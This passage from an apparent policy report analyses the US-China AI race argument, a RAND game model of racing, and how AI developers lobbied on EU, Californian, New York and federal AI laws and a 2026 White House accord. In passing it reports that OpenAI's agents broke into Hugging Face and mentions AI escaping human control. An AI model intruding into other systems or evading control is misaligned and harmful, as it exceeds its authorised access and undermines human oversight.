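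A short lead doesn't clearly favour either side of the argument over regulation. If rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains very little lasting advantage. But a country that is only four months ahead would lose its lead if a rule delayed it by six months. Whether losing the lead matters depends on what the country could do with those few months.

### Whether rules slow developers down

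Companies say that compliance takes money and staff away from research, and that reviews delay products in a field where a model can be out of date within months. They also warn that business will move elsewhere. OpenAI told the British government that developers choose where to train models partly based on how easy the rules are to follow. Abiri accepts that bad regulation can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank reforms cost American banks over $50 billion a year.

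He argues that well-designed rules need not slow anyone down. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut their authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. However, both examples compare one form of regulation with a slower one, and an AI developer that now needs no approval would still lose time under either. A 9.9-month review would take more than twice as long as DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's o1.

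Rules affect a race by slowing one side more than the other. David Sacks complained in January 2025 that President Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his order on AI without asking whether China would do the same. But China had had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Abiri reports that Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot's security assessment. This undermines the idea that China is an unregulated rival, though it also shows that rules can delay a developer by months. Later Chinese models usually passed within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit.

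Abiri gives no compliance costs for laws on frontier AI safety, but developers' practices are a rough guide. California's SB 53 has probably delayed the leading developers very little, since they already published the safety protocols it requires. OpenAI's monitoring since the Hugging Face breach is a greater burden, with a 20% computing overhead. If a law imposed the same overhead on all American AI work, a tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink to about eightfold.

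Some proposed laws would directly limit the pace of development, as Amodei has urged. Abiri's reply doesn't work for these laws, because they are meant to slow developers down. Their supporters have to show that a lead is worth less than it seems, or that the other side would slow down too.

### Whether arriving first makes a country safer

Supporters of the third premise argue that a much stronger country can deter attacks, and that a democracy would use powerful AI better than a dictatorship. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner added that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to do extra safety work at the most dangerous moment.

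*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, an outcome worth A to that country and B to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers each country's payoff by c, which represents the shared danger of catastrophe.

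Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 25 percentage points. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the higher chance is worth 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared danger is smaller than that gain and when it is larger.

| Choices | Shared danger of 10 | Shared danger of 30 |
|---|---|---|
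| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

With a danger of 10, accelerating pays whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With a danger of 30, neither country gains by breaking away from a shared baseline, so restraint can last. The formula also connects the first premise to the third, because if leads are brief, being second is nearly as good as being first. With A at 70 and B at 50, the gain from accelerating alone drops to 5, and a danger of 10 is enough to deter it.

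But in both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. This is the best formal support for the argument from China, since it holds however large the danger is. The result depends, though, on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger to what the first has created, which Abraham and colleagues list among those that later work could change. If the second racer added another 30, a country would get 0 by joining the race and 10 by holding back.

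Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because ordinary progress then counts for more and each country has time to punish a rival that abandons restraint. A country can punish its rival only if it can verify what the rival is doing.

Abiri objects to the third premise mainly because a country can't keep dangerous capabilities to itself. Outsiders can steal or copy a model, so the winner of a hasty race may also be arming its enemies. An AI system that escapes human control would also endanger the country that built it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on a government willing to use its lead to work on safety, and argues that the Trump administration has shown little concern for keeping superintelligent AI under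 control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals differ somewhat from those its makers intended. A government with that view would be unlikely to slow down when Aschenbrenner's plan required it, and without rules it would have few ways to make companies slow down.

### How talk of a race can create one

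AI risk researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have warned that talk of a race can create one. In RAND's model, at a danger of 30, two countries could either both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. A speech about winning the race could change those expectations, and so start a race, even if nothing else had changed. Arbel and Tokson describe the same process as a security dilemma, in which each country's investment looks like a threat to the other and provokes more investment.

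China's public plans don't suggest that it is racing to build AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for its AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into a central project. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

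China does compete hard in AI. In 2018, Xi Jinping called for the country to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and the heads of several Chinese developers say they want to build AGI. Abiri points out that the government dropped a proposed licensing requirement from its 2023 rules, apparently to help Chinese companies. He cautions that outsiders have to infer the government's intentions from public messages because its internal discussions are secret.

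Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric has made caution harder to defend in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is a single anecdote about debate rather than a change in policy. The rhetoric has not ruled out diplomacy. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI.

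### Whether the argument persuades the public

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% call US leadership extremely or very important.

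People can want their country to lead in AI without wanting to give up rules to do so. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll that made voters choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. TIME reported similar scepticism about racing in an earlier poll. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another such result, though a coalition of artists campaigning for limits on AI paid for that survey.

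A forced choice shows what people prefer when they see both sides together, but not whether hearing about China changes their minds. An experiment can test this by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one on a US–China arms race. Only one message had a clear effect, and it moved people away from racing. Among those who saw it, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27% lower. The experiment did not measure support for regulation.

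*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys seven countries and finds the strongest support for regulating AI in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Chinese government doesn't have to follow public opinion, but the finding doesn't support the idea that only Americans want limits.

### "If we stop, someone worse leads"

Companies, including safety-focused ones, make a similar argument about each other. A developer that considers itself careful can say that if it stopped, a less careful rival would take its place. Anthropic's 2026 policy, under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead, amounts to a written version of this argument.

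The two versions of the argument have opposite implications for regulation. A company that fears a reckless American competitor can use the argument to justify not stopping on its own, but it has a reason to welcome a law that binds them both. Only the version about rival states gives it a reason to oppose the law, because American law can't bind Chinese developers.

Amodei has also used the argument about a race between states. He told the Senate in 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, but that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. In its submission on the Action Plan, Anthropic supported American "dominance" in AI and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. But it also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly, and Amodei has called for tighter controls on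 chip exports. Anthropic therefore uses the race to argue for some rules and against others.

The version of the argument about companies is hard to check from outside. If the leader stops, the company in second place takes the lead, and it may be more or less careful. Each developer judges its rivals' caution and has a commercial reason to judge it harshly. A careful developer that stays in the race also adds to the pressure on its rivals, which could make them less careful.

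### Sponsors and believers

Companies promoted the race story early. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded his account was only a sales pitch.

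Yet officials have also acted on the belief even when it hurt a rich company. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and further restrictions in 2025 were expected to cost Nvidia $8 billion of sales in one quarter.

Some sponsors of the belief that America had to reach AGI first were focused on safety. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government, as well as RAND and another think tank, which both appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, and the article's author co-wrote the study it is based on. This influence did not depend on revenue from early AI products, so it fits premise 4 poorly. It also counts against premise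 5, since people worried about catastrophe seem to have helped persuade Washington to adopt the belief.

An official can believe in the race and still support regulation. Biden's administration wanted to beat China, but it also issued an order requiring developers to report on safety. Trump's administration revoked that order, citing the same race. Several of his AI appointees had worked for or invested in technology companies. Those ties may have influenced their views, or he may have chosen them because they already agreed with him.

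The argument's influence in Washington therefore probably comes mostly from conviction, while money has more effect on which policies officials use the argument to support. This would fit Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying is a way of helping allies. Money and conviction together have not always been enough to get a policy passed. Supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws said the country needed it to beat China, but almost every senator voted to remove it.

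Chip exports are a useful test because Nvidia's interests conflict with the simplest version of the race argument, that America should keep the best chips from China. Nvidia argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and David Sacks argued it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. The Trump administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Its officials may have believed Sacks's theory or been persuaded by Nvidia's months of lobbying, but either way they could describe the sales as a way to win the race.

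## What developers asked for and what the laws became

Outsiders can only guess how much Nvidia's lobbying influenced the decision on chip exports, because the administration did not publish drafts of it. Legislation leaves a better record because bills go through several versions and developers often put their requests in writing. Anyone can compare those requests with the changes to a bill, but a match does not prove influence, since legislators may have changed a clause for other reasons.

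### OpenAI's requests in Europe

The European Union's AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk. Systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, must meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not deal with general-purpose models, which customers can use for almost anything. By 2022 legislators were debating whether a model like GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, should count as high-risk because someone might use it for a high-risk purpose.

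OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent EU officials a seven-page paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

In the paper, OpenAI first asked for a change to a draft exemption. The exemption let a provider avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI argued that this condition would discourage companies from looking for misuse, since a company that never looked would keep its exemption. It proposed replacing the condition with duties to assess misuse periodically and take reasonable steps against it. The criticism is fair, though the new wording would also have suited OpenAI, which said it already took many such steps.

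OpenAI also wanted to remove a parliamentary amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text for human writing. The amendment could have covered nearly every language model, and OpenAI suggested relying on the Act's labelling duties instead. In its two remaining, narrower requests, OpenAI asked that companies be able to install safety updates without repeating the Act's conformity assessment, and that minor uses in hiring and education not count as high-risk. One of its customers, for example, used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions.

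The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 met several of these requests. It did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment on human-like text. It also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The final Act kept a version of it but did not give safety updates the general exception OpenAI wanted.

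Others had asked for much the same. Microsoft and Google had lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use, rather than on the model's developer. The draft exemption for general-purpose models came from the French government, which circulated it in June 2022, three months before OpenAI's paper. The amendment on human-like text was so broad that it might have failed without lobbying. OpenAI's influence is most plausible on small points like the job descriptions, where it gave officials an example and replacement wording.

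OpenAI sent the paper two months before it launched ChatGPT, when it had little revenue. The paper offered officials technical knowledge and draft text, the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe. The case shows how a developer might influence a law without the income that, under premise 4, pays for influence.

ChatGPT's success then led Parliament to add duties for companies such as OpenAI that developed "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Its text required them to prevent illegal content, disclose their use of copyrighted material and assess risks. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported this separate category. But in May 2023 Altman had said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew.

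### Mistral and three governments

Parliament still had to agree on a final text with the EU's national governments. At a technical committee meeting on 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy unexpectedly opposed regulating foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

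France, Germany and Italy at first proposed codes of conduct without penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The code would be mandatory only for companies that chose to sign it, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

They lost on the main question, because the agreement negotiators reached in December 2023 contained binding duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". Developers of those models must test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1 billion for OpenAI if it earns the $35 billion it expects in 2026.

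But the agreement also contained terms that suited Mistral. It exempted most open-weight models from some of the paperwork and presumed systemic risk only above 10^25 training operations, which probably left out all of Mistral's models at the time. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. When the code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral agreed to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

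Mistral was seven months old in November 2023 and had almost no revenue, so its influence can't have come from early commercial success. But it had a well-connected adviser, Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs. The French and German governments also wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, and might have opposed the rules without much encouragement. This resembles Lindblom's account of governments that depend on business investment, except that these governments were still mostly hoping for the investment.

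The EU has since delayed the high-risk rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and large industrial firms such as Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a shorter delay that November, and the EU adopted one in 2026. The rules for uses such as hiring moved by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved by a year, to August 2028.

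Companies got most of what they asked for here, partly because the technical standards for complying were late. The delay also benefits companies that use AI in hiring or medicine more than it benefits frontier developers, whose main duties under the Act had applied since August 2025. The delay is good evidence that industry can postpone a law, but much weaker evidence that frontier developers did so.

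### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was much stricter than the state's present law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire independent auditors every year from 2026. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued them for violations.

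In July 2024 Anthropic sent the legislature a letter asking it to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. In August the legislature removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Wiener, the bill's author, said that the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns. Few cases of a developer influencing a bill are so well documented.

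Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Elon Musk supported it, although he ran a competing developer that it would have covered.

The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models, so his objection about model size can't fully explain the veto. The two bills differed more in how much they required of developers than in which models they covered.

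Start-up investors, some academics and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, joined developers in opposing SB 1047. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This suggests he was thinking about the state's economy, which he could have done whether or not those companies had lobbied him.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, among other measures. SB 53 follows this approach by requiring large developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and before passing the bill, the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

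OpenAI did not support SB 53. It wrote to Newsom in August 2025 that California should treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The law grants a small part of this request by letting the state accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules. Anthropic backed the bill, and Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

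### New York's law after amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53. New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, which gives developers a second chance to weaken the bill after the legislature passes it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
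|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | Up to 30% of the computing cost of training | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

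The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, but this probably matters less than it seems, because neither a $10 million fine nor a $1 million fine would deter Anthropic. At a revenue run rate of $65 billion, the company takes in $10 million in about 80 minutes and $1 million in about eight. Removing the ban on release was a larger concession, because the original law would have given the state a reason to intervene before a dangerous model reached the public.

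As passed, the law would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The amendments also delayed the effective date to 1 January 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final law and called for national legislation. Trade associations and investors had opposed the stricter version, and Leading the Future had already announced a campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores. But Hochul also had her own reasons to copy California's law. Two similar state laws are easier for companies to follow than two different ones, and President Trump had signed an order against "onerous" state AI laws only days earlier. Developers did not get everything they wanted from the amendments. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office to oversee them, so its law is somewhat stricter than California's.

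### The attempt to override the states

Developers have wanted Congress to pass a law, but so far it has not. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, which passed by a single vote. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had pressed for the ban. Anthropic opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

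The margin makes the ban look less popular than it was. Its main supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who opposed the ban, to shorten it to five years. When she withdrew, the ban no longer had enough votes, and Cruz voted to remove it. Still, developers lost to a broad coalition of Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups, none of which had as much money as the companies.

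Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". OpenAI and Google had made similar arguments when they asked for preemption, but Trump's advisers already agreed with them.

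The order cannot repeal a state law and has mostly worked by threat. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, the frontier AI bill, and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, now plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith. The letter is good evidence of the administration's influence but only indirect evidence of developers' influence, since it doesn't show that any of them asked for it.

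xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". xAI got much of what it wanted, but Polis had stated doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the state had already postponed it once before the lawsuits were filed.

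In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

Industry opposition did not stop Connecticut from enacting SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May. Lamont signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

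### Congress before and after the elections

In Congress, supporters of preemption have gradually asked for less. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years instead of ten. The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

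State legislators also objected in a letter that month, in which 203 of them from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the provision to have state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It had no general freeze and would have blocked new state duties only on transparency, audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the narrowing mattered less to frontier developers than it might seem. The bill left states free to regulate businesses that use AI and to protect children, but those areas matter more to other companies.

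Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the clause into a "floor". A state could, for example, require audits even if the federal law did not, which the July version would have prevented. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

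A federal floor would defeat much of the purpose of preemption for the industry, because states could still set stricter rules that differ from one another. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said in December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies need a consistent national standard. CCIA had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly companies would adopt AI.

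Trahan began the rewrite after two years of rising lobbying budgets and a campaign in which AI donors spent heavily on candidates who favoured a national framework. The election result probably explains the rewrite better than any change in lobbying, since Democrats no longer need to offer as much to win Republican votes. No version has passed, and a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

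### OpenAI's call for binding rules

OpenAI changed its public position during 2026. In March 2025 it had warned the White House that state AI laws could weaken national security. On 9 September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that he asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, and promised that OpenAI would support state legislation until Congress acted. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also requested mandatory evaluations of models before deployment.

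OpenAI also endorsed four California bills. It said it had earlier declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Newsom signed two of the four, SB 813 and AB 1405, that same day. Endorsements made so late can hardly have affected the text of the bills, though they might have made the bills easier to sign.

The two laws are also mild. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 has a state agency set criteria for approving independent organisations that evaluate AI risks, but does not itself require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must be independent, keep records and report their results. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. The laws could make later audit requirements easier to enforce, but developers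 give up little by supporting them.

The federal request would place a greater burden on OpenAI if Congress granted it, because the company would have to accept outside assessments and perhaps wait for an evaluation before a release. But Diario TI points out that Lehane did not name a particular federal bill. A company can support regulation in general and still oppose every detailed proposal, as Leufer accused OpenAI of doing in Europe. He said the company had gone from "Please regulate us" to refusing once legislators proposed to make its own safety practices a legal minimum.

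OpenAI may have meant what it said in September. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and its staff would have seen capabilities grow before the public did. It also had commercial reasons to change its position. It was preparing to go public, reporters were uncovering more incidents involving its agents, and binding rules would also hold back its rivals. How OpenAI acts on a specific bill, such as Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act, will be better evidence of its sincerity than the announcement.

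### The White House Accord

Twenty days after calling for more than voluntary commitments, OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, carries the signatures of Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, sets out four layers:

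1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the work.

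The third layer is stricter on paper than SB 53, from which California's legislators had removed compulsory audits. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord includes no common testing method or penalties. A company could hire a lenient auditor, receive a bad report and release the model anyway without breaking any law.

The accord may still have some legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that commitments like these can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If an unaudited model caused an accident, a victim's lawyer could point out that six leading developers had called audits "critical". The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into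 laws or regulations".

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" a few days later, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). With these deadlines, outsiders can at least check whether a company has kept its word.

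The administration needed little persuading to accept an accord without penalties, though the result looks like a success for developers that want light rules. Vice President JD Vance used the announcement to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly asked for binding laws that month or earlier, but did not get them.

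### Where developers won and lost

| Measure | What developers wanted | What happened | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, 2022–23 | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google: exclude general-purpose models | Mostly granted | An earlier French draft; an overly broad amendment |
| EU foundation-model rules, 2023 | Mistral and Aleph Alpha: avoid strict regulation | Binding duties, with lighter terms for smaller and open models | ChatGPT's success; governments' hopes for European companies |
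| EU delay, 2026 | Mistral and industrial firms: a two-year pause | 12 to 16 months for high-risk rules | Late technical standards |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic: amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta: no bill | Amended, then vetoed | Opposition from politicians and investors |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic: pass it; OpenAI: accept federal and EU commitments instead | Passed without audits | Advice from the governor's experts |
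| RAISE Act, 2025 | Trade associations and investors: block or weaken it | Signed with lighter terms and a later start | Consistency with California; federal threats |
| Ten-year ban on state laws, 2025 | Google, Meta and others: pass it; Anthropic: reject it | Removed by the Senate | Governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2026 | xAI: overturn it | Replaced with a weaker law | Justice Department lawsuit; the governor's earlier doubts |
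| Connecticut's SB 5, 2026 | CCIA: veto it | Signed | The governor's own support |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | CCIA: one national standard | Rewritten to protect stricter state laws; not passed | The November elections |
| National safety rules, 2026 | OpenAI: binding rules | A voluntary accord | The administration's dislike of regulation |

Developers and their allies have usually had more success influencing what a law requires and when it takes effect than whether it passes. Europe, California and New York now have laws on frontier AI, each with lighter final terms than an earlier version. Europe and New York also gave companies more time to comply. Attempts in Congress to stop all state regulation of AI have failed.

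SB 1047 is the main exception, because most of the leading developers opposed it and it was vetoed. But SB 53 took its place a year later with much weaker terms, so what looked in 2024 like success in blocking a law now looks more like success in shaping its details. Amendments can also be necessary to get a law passed at all. Hochul might have vetoed the original RAISE Act if legislators had refused to change it, in which case accepting the amendments made New York's rules stricter than they would otherwise have been.

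The pattern could also be partly an illusion, because comparing famous laws leaves out the bills that failed early. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many of the others would have failed even without lobbying, but developers may have stopped a few important ones.

The failure of preemption fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that existing policy usually survives. To weaken a bill, a developer may need to persuade only a governor, a committee chair or a few undecided legislators, but once a state has passed the bill, the tendency to leave existing policy alone protects it.

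Developers also disagree with one another, which weakens them as a group. Anthropic backed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year ban while larger companies took the opposite positions, which probably made the larger companies' warnings less convincing. But even Anthropic asked California to soften SB 1047 before it would say anything in the bill's favour.

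## Election spending and public opinion

Developers that cannot get a bill changed can try to influence who is elected to vote on the next one. In the 2026 elections, developers did this mainly through Leading the Future, whose donors want light national rules, and Public First, whose donors want stricter ones.

### A strategy borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to Sledge, Fairshake built a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked, and gave to allies and possible allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, and he lost. HR NEWS reports that Josh Vlasto, one of the two strategists who run Leading the Future, is a former Fairshake spokesman.

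A fund like this can influence legislation without winning many seats. Suppose it spends $8 million defeating a legislator who wrote an AI law, and 200 other legislators notice. If each becomes five percentage points less likely to sponsor a strict bill, there will be ten fewer such bills on average, at a cost of $800,000 each. Fortune (2026) describes the AI committees as looking for politicians, not voters. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out", according to Daily Caller News Foundation.

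Deterrence like this is hard to observe, because nobody can list the ten missing bills or tell which of the 200 legislators would have sponsored them. Spending doesn't measure it well either, because a group with credible threats seldom has to carry them out. Leading the Future had roughly $31 million in its accounts in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and HR NEWS reports that its network still had $34 million in late October. The group may have lost confidence in its advertising, or it may have held the money so that members of the next Congress would see it.

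### What the two networks spent and won

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit, with two races still undecided at the time. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These success rates, 85% and 59%, provide almost no evidence of which network had more effect.

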